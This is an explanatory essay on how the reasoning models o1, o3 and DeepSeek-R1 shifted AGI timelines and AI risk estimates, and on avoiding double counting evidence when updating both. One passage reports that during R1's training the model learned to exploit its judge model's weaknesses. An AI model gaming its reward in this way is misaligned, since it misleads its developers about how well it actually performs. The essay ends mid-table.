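# How o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 changed AI timelines and risk estimates, and whether the changes were coherent

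## The three models, and where forecasts stood before them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed exact definition. Researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters have for years published dates by which they expect it, and many have added a probability that it ends in catastrophe. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the American company OpenAI presented o1 and o3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1. All three models write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Their scores in mathematics and programming led many observers to expect AGI sooner. Some of those observers also changed their minds about the danger, and it is not obvious that the same test results justified both changes. Judging this requires knowing what the models had shown and what people believed beforehand.

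### Dates, risks and their fine print

For forecasters, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In an undated snapshot of *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the combined median of 1,516 forecasters is November 2027. A quarter of the probability falls before mid-December 2025 and another quarter after June 2032, including 1.8% after 2200. The forecasters could move that last quarter decades later without changing the median.

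A risk estimate, often called P(doom), is the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI. It needs a deadline and a specific outcome, because extinction is a much narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity. If someone moves her expected date for AGI from 2110 to 2060 but thinks AGI is exactly as dangerous as before, her probability of extinction by 2100 has to rise. Her probability of extinction at any time can stay the same, unless she also thinks that an earlier arrival leaves too little time to prepare. Her conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives in a stated period, has not changed.

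The definition of AGI matters just as much. Metaculus runs one question on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on the first "general" AI system. For the weak version, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the criteria, a system must

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge;
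- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and have general robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, calls this definition both too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of the field, and too lax, because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas. A system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

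### How a reasoning model learns

A language model first learns by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. For several years, developers improved models mainly by making this stage bigger, but by the autumn of 2024 reports were circulating that the gains no longer kept pace with the size. Reasoning models get a further round of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1 or o3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how such a model is trained, describing DeepSeek's own method.

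They started from an ordinary pretrained model and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result, or competition programming tasks where a computer runs the submitted code against test cases. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, each with a passage of reasoning (the chain of thought) followed by an answer. A fixed rule scored every attempt for a correct answer and a correct layout. Nobody graded the reasoning. Training then made the better attempts more probable, according to how each compared with the others in its group:

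$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs many problems that the model can solve some of the time.

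On the 2024 AIME, a competition for top US school mathematicians, R1-Zero (the version that DeepSeek trained in this way alone) improved its accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although its trainers had given it no examples of either. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out habits that the model had already learned in pretraining.

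Reasoning models are more accurate when they use more computation to produce longer answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's scores on the same competition. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. GPT-4o, its earlier model, scored 12%. Accuracy also rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning. This gave the companies two new ways to improve models by spending money, at a time when the old way looked doubtful, and *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer for AI safety researchers, drew the strong conclusion that it "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI."

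### Three announcements in about four months

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It was weaker than the figures above suggest. It solved about 45% of the AIME problems in single attempts, while the 74% was the score of the finished o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. People who compared its answers with GPT-4o's, without knowing which was which, preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. It hid the raw text partly for competitive reasons and partly so that its own staff could monitor it.

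OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and two of its results drew the most attention. One was on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians and introduced only weeks earlier. The best previous model had solved about 2% of them; OpenAI said that o3 solved about 25%. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that this was far better than his team had expected so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that AI would not solve the hardest problems for several years. People cited o3's score as evidence against his guess, which was a little unfair because a model could score 25% without solving any of the hardest problems.

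The other result was on ARC-AGI, a set of small grid puzzles that most people find easy and on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The price of the second run was not public at the time, but Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, pointed to figures that allowed an estimate. The cheaper mode had cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each, and 172 times that is about $2,900, which is where the widely repeated "roughly $3,000 a task" came from. ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 a puzzle, has since recalculated o3's cost with later prices and now lists $4,560 a puzzle.

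In December 2024, ARC Prize called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and told readers to update their intuitions about AI, but the same post also gave reasons for restraint. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize also reported that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, expected it to score below 30% on the next edition of the benchmark, and said it was not AGI. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known then that the o3 released in April 2025 would be a different model, which The Decoder reported scored 41% on the same benchmark at low computation and 53% at medium.

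This first edition of ARC-AGI was already saturating when o3 took it, according to ARC Prize's December post. A large ensemble of low-compute programs from the contest site Kaggle could by then score 81% on the benchmark's private evaluation set.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. In single attempts it solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, about the same as o1. It differed from o1 and o3 in that DeepSeek released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download it, run it and retrain it, or strip out its safety training. DeepSeek also described its method. In December, ARC Prize had supposed that o3 depended on chains of thought written and labelled by human experts, which would have made such models slow and expensive to improve. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without them. For forecasters, the weights and the method were evidence, separate from any score, about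 how many developers could now make progress by the same route.

The published method also depended on having a rule that could check the answer. For writing and other tasks without such a rule, Guo and colleagues had to use a second model as the judge, and they found that with long training the first model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They therefore used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better there than its predecessor. Most definitions of AGI include a lot of work that no rule can check. Forecasters had reason to move their AGI dates much earlier if they expected skill at checkable problems to carry over to this other work, but much less reason if they did not. The scores available that winter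 could not show which expectation was right.

### How Metaculus and Manifold arrive at a number

Much of the evidence about how opinion moved comes from two websites. On Metaculus, according to its guide *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and forecast on questions with written criteria. Forecasters stake no money and are scored when the question resolves, which for AGI may take many years. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent entries more weight and by default leaves out bots. A few wild guesses hardly affect a median. The weighting by recency lets it respond quickly to news, and also gives more influence to people who forecast after the news.

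The community prediction on Metaculus can move without any forecaster changing their mind. In an example from the site's help pages, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws. When a median date on Metaculus jumps in the weeks after a famous announcement, some of the jump may come from new forecasters joining.

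Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. Users start with 1,000 units and buy shares in YES or NO, and the share price serves as the probability. Traders with more to spend can move the probability further, whereas Metaculus doesn't allow large stakes. A market's terms can be loose. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on whether "industry experts" agreed that it had happened, and one user declined to bet because such experts are biased, in that user's view. Another put 500 units on NO, citing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement that a single system meet all the criteria. His reasons have very little bearing on when AI will do most people's jobs.

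Even when the two sites use the same definition, their headline figures are different statistics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the harder Metaculus question but displays a mean year (2036 in one undated snapshot) rather than a median. Forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median.

Neither site selects its participants to represent a wider population. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI, and a comparison in its review shows how much this could matter. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record on short-range political and economic questions. One group of them, polled in 2022, gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030,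 using the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two polls presumably explains part of the gap of nearly twenty years, and the choice of people probably explains some of the rest.

### What researchers and forecasters had said by 2023

The broadest baseline comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey's version of AGI was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

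The 2047 date is less certain than it looks. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The 50% date was also 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. AI researchers also had a record of underestimating progress in their own field. In 2022, as 80,000 Hours notes, they expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

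For danger there is a second baseline, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular risks, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Since nobody can wait until 2100 to hand out prizes, the organisers rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the medians for AI, and they sit beside the survey's like this:

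| Who, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
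| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |

The second row describes a special case of the first but has twice its probability, so the survey's averages are inconsistent. This does not mean that any respondent was inconsistent, because each saw only one of the survey's three questions. In the tournament, the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters remained after months of argument. The experts' 3% comes from only the 29 who answered the extinction question.

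Between the survey's 2022 and 2023 editions, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the medians on the two extinction questions that Grace and colleagues repeated stayed at 5% and 10%. Neither question had a deadline, so respondents could expect AGI sooner and keep the same risk estimate without contradicting themselves.

The tournament's figures did have a deadline, and after the tournament ended the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' original estimate therefore seems to have been low largely because they doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070. For a single consistent person, the original estimate can't be smaller than the conditional one multiplied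 by the probability of AGI by 2070, so 0.225% and 1% would cap that probability at 22.5%. Yet the superforecasters' median probability of AGI, on the Metaculus definition, was already 25% by the late 2040s. Part of the mismatch must come from differing definitions, because the follow-up's, as Hadshar gives it, is much more demanding and requires cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The rest may come from treating a group's medians as if one person held them all.

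## When one piece of evidence may change two estimates

A forecaster who read about o3 in December 2024 could have learned that AI was getting better at hard mathematics faster than she had thought, which bears on when AGI will arrive. She could also have learned that the improvement came from rewarding a model for right answers after long written reasoning, which bears on how well people will be able to control such systems. She can change both her AGI date and her risk estimate because of one announcement without violating probability theory. But it would be a mistake to count the earlier date twice when raising her risk estimate. This is easy to do without noticing, because few people have written down how their risk estimate depends on the date.

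### One sum for both estimates

Call the evidence $E$, catastrophe $C$, the period in which AGI arrives $t$, and alignment tractability $a$. Alignment tractability means how feasible it is, with the methods and time available, to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The risk after seeing the evidence is

$$P(C \mid E) = \sum_{t,a} P(C \mid t,a)\; P(t,a \mid E)$$

For each combination of arrival period and tractability, the forecaster multiplies her risk estimate by the combination's probability, then adds up the results. The evidence changes the probabilities she assigns to the combinations but not her risk estimate within each one.

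That last part is an assumption. Someone might think R1's open weights make AGI more dangerous at any date and level of tractability, because careless developers can build on them. The sum would then need a third variable for who builds AGI. Most people who publish a P(doom) don't even break it down by date, so two variables are enough to start with.

Because the definition of tractability includes the word "time", it can lead someone to count a shortage of time twice, even before any evidence comes in. She might call alignment hard partly because AGI is near, and also give near AGI a higher risk because there is little time to prepare. In the example below, the shortage of time affects only the risks, and "hard" and "tractable" describe only the methods.

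Let the forecaster give a 40% chance to early AGI, say before 2035, and think it equally likely that alignment is hard or tractable whatever the date. Her risks are these:

| | Alignment hard | Alignment tractable |
|---|---|---|
| AGI early | 50% | 20% |
| AGI late | 30% | 10% |

Early AGI with hard alignment has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it contributes 0.2 × 50%, or 10 percentage points, to her total risk. The other three combinations contribute 4, 9 and 3 points, which brings the total to 26%. Her conditional risk is 35% if AGI comes early and 20% if it comes late.

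Now a company announces a striking result, and she raises her probability of early AGI to 60%. If she changes nothing else, her total risk estimate rises by three points, to 29%. The rise is small because she moved only 20 percentage points of probability from late to early AGI, and she considers early AGI 15 points more dangerous.

The same result may also change her estimate of how hard alignment is. If the model reasons in plain language, she may think developers will be able to read its reasoning and catch bad intentions. If she lowers her probability of hard alignment from 50% to 40%, her total is 26.4%, almost exactly where it started. (At 38.5% the two changes would cancel.) So someone who brings their AGI date forward and leaves their risk estimate alone has not necessarily forgotten to update it. Or she may conclude instead that a model rewarded only for its answers will learn to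 cheat. If she raises her probability of hard alignment to 60%, the total is 31.6%. She can reach any of these figures with a single, proper update.

### Counting the date twice

Suppose she has correctly raised her risk estimate from 26% to 29% because AGI looks nearer. She then multiplies the 29% by 0.35/0.26, because early AGI is more dangerous than average (35% against her old 26%), and gets 39%. This counts the extra danger of early AGI twice, since the 29% already included it. Her new estimate is higher than the 35% she would hold if she were certain that AGI was coming early. To hold 39% coherently, with early AGI at 60%, she would have to think that alignment was 88% likely to be hard.

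Probably nobody does this multiplication on paper. More likely, she raises her risk estimate on the day of the announcement because AGI looks nearer. A month later, when someone asks for her P(doom), she remembers that her timeline has shortened and adds a bit more.

The same mistake can be shown with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and updating on the evidence multiplies the odds by that ratio. Going from 40% to 60% takes the odds of early AGI from 2:3 to 3:2, a ratio of 2.25. If she applies that ratio again, her probability of early AGI rises to 77% and her total risk to 31.6%. She could have properly reached the same total by raising her probability of hard alignment to 60%, so an outsider who sees only the total has to look at her dates and her reasons to tell which she did.

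She could also double-count evidence about methods. Suppose she arrived at 35% for early AGI by picturing a system much like today's, a language model with a lot of reinforcement learning on top. Then o1 comes out and fits that description. If she raises the 35% to 45% because o1 uses reinforcement learning, she is treating something she had already assumed as new evidence, and her total rises from 29% to 35%.

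She might instead have thought early AGI only 50% likely to come by this route, and put the risk at 45% by this route and 25% by any other, which averages to 35%. If o1 then persuades her that the route is 80% likely, her risk given early AGI should rise to 41%, and her total to 32.6%. Whether the increase is a mistake therefore depends on what she expected beforehand, and most people leave no record of that.

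These cases give a test for anyone who changed both estimates. The test is to hold the person's conditional risks fixed and calculate how far the new dates alone should have moved their risk estimate. Any remaining change in the risk estimate needs a separate reason that bears on danger and that the person had not already assumed. The test is lenient, because a big enough change of mind about alignment can explain almost any pair of numbers. If someone publishes two numbers without reasons, one can say only that they have not shown their revision to be coherent.

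### How much the date matters

The test needs a figure for how much more dangerous early AGI is, and few people have offered one. elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of two online forums for their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) for each period in which AGI might arrive. The username belongs to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who posted his own answers on the same day and called them exploratory:

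| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Probability | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80 |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40 |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10 |

The contributions add up to 50.45%. If he had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his estimate would have risen by less than ten points, to 60%. Even certainty that it would arrive before 2025 would have added less than fifteen points.

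The slope is so gentle because he thought extra years would help mostly in one of three kinds of world. He gave a 10% chance to a world in which ordinary precautions are enough, where the date hardly matters. He gave another 20% to worlds where hard technical work solves alignment. Extra years would help mostly in these, though he noted that a longer wait might mean less time working with strong systems. In the last 20%, the technical work needs a lot of help from governance. He was unsure whether delay would help or hurt there, since the companies in the lead at a later date might care less about alignment. The figures are one person's intuitions, very roughly translated into numbers, and he noted that their total was consistent with his original guess of about 50%. A reader asked which definition of AGI he was using, but the thread has no reply.

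Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, saw a stronger link between timing and risk. In a comment on the copy of elifland's thread on the forum LessWrong, he said he was fairly confident that the risk would be very high if AGI came soon. He said his overall estimate would be below 50% if he shared the researcher Ajeya Cotra's later timelines.

In October 2022 Metaculus opened a question on the same subject, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022). An undated snapshot puts the risk at 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 28% in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–59 and 15% in 2060–99. It isn't certain whose figures these are, because the column is headed "My Prediction" and there is no count of forecasters. Metaculus' *Will a U.S. President’s State of the Union address mention the issue*, a question about AI existential risk in the same layout, shows 41% for 2030 and 73% for 2040.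 The same question appears in a list beside Barnett's *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI* (2023), with 40%, 69% and a count of 62 forecasters. The near match suggests that the layout shows the community's forecasts despite the heading, but that is an inference. The thread is the safer source because the author of every number in it is known.

The Metaculus figures can illustrate a more realistic change than sudden certainty. Someone who spreads her probability over the four periods as 34%, 34%, 20% and 12% has a total risk estimate of 31.5%. If she brings her dates forward by about a year, the spread might become 40%, 31%, 17% and 12%, which raises her estimate to 33.2%, an increase of less than two points. Each percentage point she moves from the 2030s to 2025–29 adds 0.22 points of risk, so adding ten points this way would require moving 45 points out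 of the 2030s, where she had only 34 to begin with. A very large change in her dates could still raise her estimate substantially, since certainty about 2025–29 would bring it to 50%.

A third source estimates the slope from the pace of alignment research. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the risk at 50% if superintelligent AI were built that same year. That is between the 90% or more he thinks plausible with no alignment research and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for this century, which assumes serious effort. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He calls both numbers very uncertain, and the constant rate is also a guess. Progress might slow if the easy discoveries come first, while a growing number of researchers would speed it up.

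The midpoints of 2025–29 and the 2030s are about seven and a half years apart, so elifland's risk estimate falls by about 0.7 points for each year that AGI arrives later, and the Metaculus figure falls by about 3, compared with 1 for McAleese's. On these numbers, if someone moves her AGI forecast two years earlier, the new date justifies adding between one and six points to her estimate of lifetime risk. The three sources are imprecise and the range is rough, but a jump of twenty points would need some other explanation.

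McAleese's slope estimates the effect of a year of delay on the risk, while the thread and the Metaculus question are about how dangerous AGI is given that it arrives in a certain period. For those two, the reasons for a late arrival matter. Kokotajlo expected AGI soon, so many of the worlds in which it arrives only in 2042 looked strange to him. In one, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a ban on AI that holds for 15 years, until North Korea builds it. Computing power is cheap by then, and AI's abilities grow faster once someone starts developing it. He thought such a world was probably more dangerous than one where AGI takes until 2042 simply because it is difficult to build.

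So some news about when AGI will arrive also changes conditional risks. A forecaster may reasonably lower her risk estimate by a different amount if AGI is delayed five years by disappointing training methods than if it is delayed five years by government intervention. The reason also matters when AGI is expected sooner. McAleese observes that alignment research becomes more relevant as AGI approaches, because researchers can be more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble AGI. A result like o1's could both shorten the time left and help researchers choose what to work on.

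### Risk by a deadline and risk at any time

All the totals so far had no deadline, or a very distant one. When the deadline is near, the estimated risk depends far more on when AGI arrives. Suppose someone thinks AGI is sure to arrive eventually, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it comes, and would cause it soon after arriving. If she raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 40% to 60%, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2035 rises from 8% to 12%, while her estimate of the risk at any time stays at 20%.

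For the forecaster in the four-way example, who thinks early AGI is more dangerous, the risk by 2035 rises from 14% to 21%, but the lifetime risk only from 26% to 29%.

McAleese explains the difference with a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *state risk* builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it, as with asteroids. A *step risk* comes all at once, when people take a dangerous step, and McAleese treats the creation of superintelligent AI as one. If the expected date of that step moves across a deadline, the estimate of risk by that deadline gains or loses all of the step's risk. McAleese also thinks that a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, which complicates estimates of existential risk from all causes. Using Ord's figures, he puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies at about 8%, close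 to Ord's 10% for AI. Expecting AGI sooner could therefore raise someone's estimate of AI risk while lowering their estimate of total risk.

Real disagreements about risk also shrink when the forecasts cover a longer period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of argument in the spring of 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Afterwards, the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The broader outcomes must account for some of the convergence, but the groups also expected AI to take over at very different times. Both thought that AI would very probably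 outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

The choice of outcome can change a risk estimate more than any plausible revision of dates. In *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, a Metaculus question that Aldred (2024) wrote, 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%, while the question about existential risk by arrival date has no figure below 15%. Aldred's question counts only extinction within five years of AGI's arrival. Because the five years start when AGI arrives, news that AGI is nearer can't raise the answer simply by putting more of the dangerous period before a calendar date.

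### Borrowed opinions and expected results

In the week after the o3 announcement, a forecaster might have seen the test scores, then an earlier date for AGI on a forecasting site, and then a post by a well-known researcher whose timeline had shortened. Suppose she would give each of these a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of early AGI if it were all she knew. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 to get 8, and her probability of early AGI rises from 40% to 84%. But if the site's forecasters and the researcher were only reacting to the scores, and would have reacted in the same way whether AGI was near or not, their reactions add no evidence beyond the scores. The combined ratio is then 2, and her probability rises to 57%.

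A researcher's reaction to a model usually repeats some of the evidence in the public scores and adds some of its own, for example if the researcher has used the model for a month or knows how it performed on private tests. How much the reaction adds depends on how much more probable it is if AGI is near than if it isn't, *given* the scores that everybody has already seen. Outsiders rarely know enough to estimate this well, but they can at least avoid counting the same scores twice in full.

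Second-hand evidence strongly influences opinion on this subject. In the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants which events by 2030 would most change their minds about the danger. For both groups, one highly informative event was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers know things that the participant doesn't, but if they are all reading the same announcement, agreement can keep growing without any new evidence. The institute also admits that it did not know how its indicator events depended on one another, so it could not say how people would respond to several of them together.

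People can also overreact to a result that they already expected. A coherent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose that in early December 2024 she gave a 20% chance to a result as strong as o3's by the end of the year. She would put the probability of early AGI at 60% if the result came and 35% if it did not. Her current probability of early AGI should then be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35% = 40%. If it were lower, she would expect it to rise on average, so she should raise it immediately.

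This limits how far the result can raise her estimate. If she had given the result a 95% chance, it could have raised her estimate from 40% to at most about 42%, because the probability of "early AGI and this result" can't exceed the probability of early AGI alone, and 0.40/0.95 is about 0.42. Someone who says a result is exactly what she expected, and then moves her AGI forecast several years earlier because of it, has contradicted herself. The same limit applies when results are released in stages. When OpenAI released the finished o1 in December 2024, its scores were little news to anyone who had read the September announcement.

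The ceiling is also a reason to ask people *in advance* how they will respond. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did this in *Conditional Trees* (2024), before o1 existed. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions about future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value as a share of the greatest possible value. A question scores well if the event would change a forecaster's estimate a lot and has a decent chance of happening.

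A question about AI killing people on a large scale while the authorities respond ineffectively scored 6.34%, and one about AI systems locking people out of money, elections or housing scored 3.55%. A popular forecasting-site question about machines reaching human-level intelligence scored 0.14%. The adversarial collaboration had similarly found that progress in many AI capabilities did not look like a strong reason for either side to change its mind. One of the best indicators the participants could find would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

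The eight superforecasters are a small sample of people who thought the risk was low, and McCaslin and colleagues report that the experts were more interested in questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. The low score for human-level intelligence could also mean that the superforecasters doubted it would happen by the question's deadline. Still, these forecasters and experts are among the few people who recorded their views before the reasoning models appeared, and the superforecasters did not expect to learn much about extinction from news of human-level AI.

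### Whether the same data can do two jobs

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a different practice that they also call double counting, in which scientists use one set of data to build or adjust a theory and then cite the same data in its support. John Worrall is the best-known defender of the view that this is illegitimate. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, describe the rule as the claim that data used to construct a model cannot also help to confirm its predictions. If a modeller keeps adjusting a model until it matches the temperature record, the match was guaranteed, so it seems odd to be impressed by it.

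Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject the rule, at least for anyone who measures support by comparing how probable rival hypotheses make the data. On that approach, they write, double counting is "entirely proper". Werndl's slides, *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, illustrate this with two models. In one, a quantity grows in proportion to time, $y = mt$, and in the other it grows with the square of time, $y = nt^2$. Suppose that measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 8 and 18. The data fix $n$ at 2, and they also give a good reason to prefer the second model, since no value of $m$ in the first comes close to all three points.

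Changing both estimates is still a mistake if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that before the measurements $n$ was equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and that, allowing for measurement error, the data had a probability of 0.3 if $n$ was 2 and practically none otherwise. The probability of the data under the second model as a whole was then 0.1. A scientist who uses the data to set $n$ to 2, and then credits the model with the full 0.3, overstates the data's support for the model by a factor of three. The forecaster who went from 29% to 39% made the same kind of mistake when she revised her dates because of the evidence and then treated the revised dates as new evidence about risk.

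Steele and Werndl seem to be right that, logically, one result may inform both $t$ and $a$. But Worrall's worry still applies to how people use evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges evidence by how severely it tests a claim, meaning how likely the test was to expose the claim if it was false. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she uses this standard to separate harmless reuse of data from harmful reuse. Someone who searches many possible correlations and reports only the impressive ones was likely to find some even if none were real. A forecaster can do the same by picking only the alarming findings from a month of AI news.

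The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines a related view, predictivism, which holds that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone fitted the theory to it afterwards. In strict Bayesian terms the order shouldn't matter if the forecaster can say honestly how probable she would have found the result beforehand, but hardly anyone can do this after the fact. Someone who wrote down in August that a success like o3's was to be expected if alignment is hard therefore deserves more trust than someone who decided so in January, after the result. Steele and Werndl concede part of this point in a later article, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016). It argues that cross-validation, in which a scientist fits a model to some of the data and checks it against the rest, supports parts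 of the intuition against double counting.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that two rational people can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. This can't happen when there is a single hypothesis and they agree on how probable it makes the evidence, but it sometimes can when another variable affects how the evidence bears on the hypothesis.

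Risk is a case of this kind because it depends on both dates and alignment. Suppose two more forecasters see the result that moved the first forecaster's probability of early AGI from 40% to 60% and of hard alignment from 50% to 40%. They agree with the first about the four risks and about how strongly the result bears on each question. The second forecaster starts out 90% sure that alignment is hard and gives early AGI 40%. The result barely changes her view of alignment but changes her dates a good deal, and her risk estimate rises from 35.6% to 38.3%. The third is already 90% sure that AGI will come early and is undecided about alignment. Her dates change little, so the lower probability of hard alignment has the larger effect, and her risk estimate falls from 33.5% to 31.3%. Neither has counted any evidence twice, though each could easily accuse the other of doing so.

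## How far AGI dates moved between September 2024 and January 2025

Whether a forecaster raised her risk estimate too far depends on how far her AGI dates had moved. By mid-January 2025, the medians of both of Metaculus's AGI questions had moved earlier by about a year, though some of that change may have happened before OpenAI announced o3.

### Old copies of two Metaculus questions

Search engines and web archives have kept old copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and a harder one about the first "general" system. Most copies record the median and the two quartiles, the dates before which a quarter and three quarters of the probability fall.

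| Question | Forecasters | Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 1,516 | Unreliable | Dec 2025 | 12 Nov 2027 | June 2032 |
| Weakly general AI | 1,523 | Unknown | Dec 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | March 2032 |
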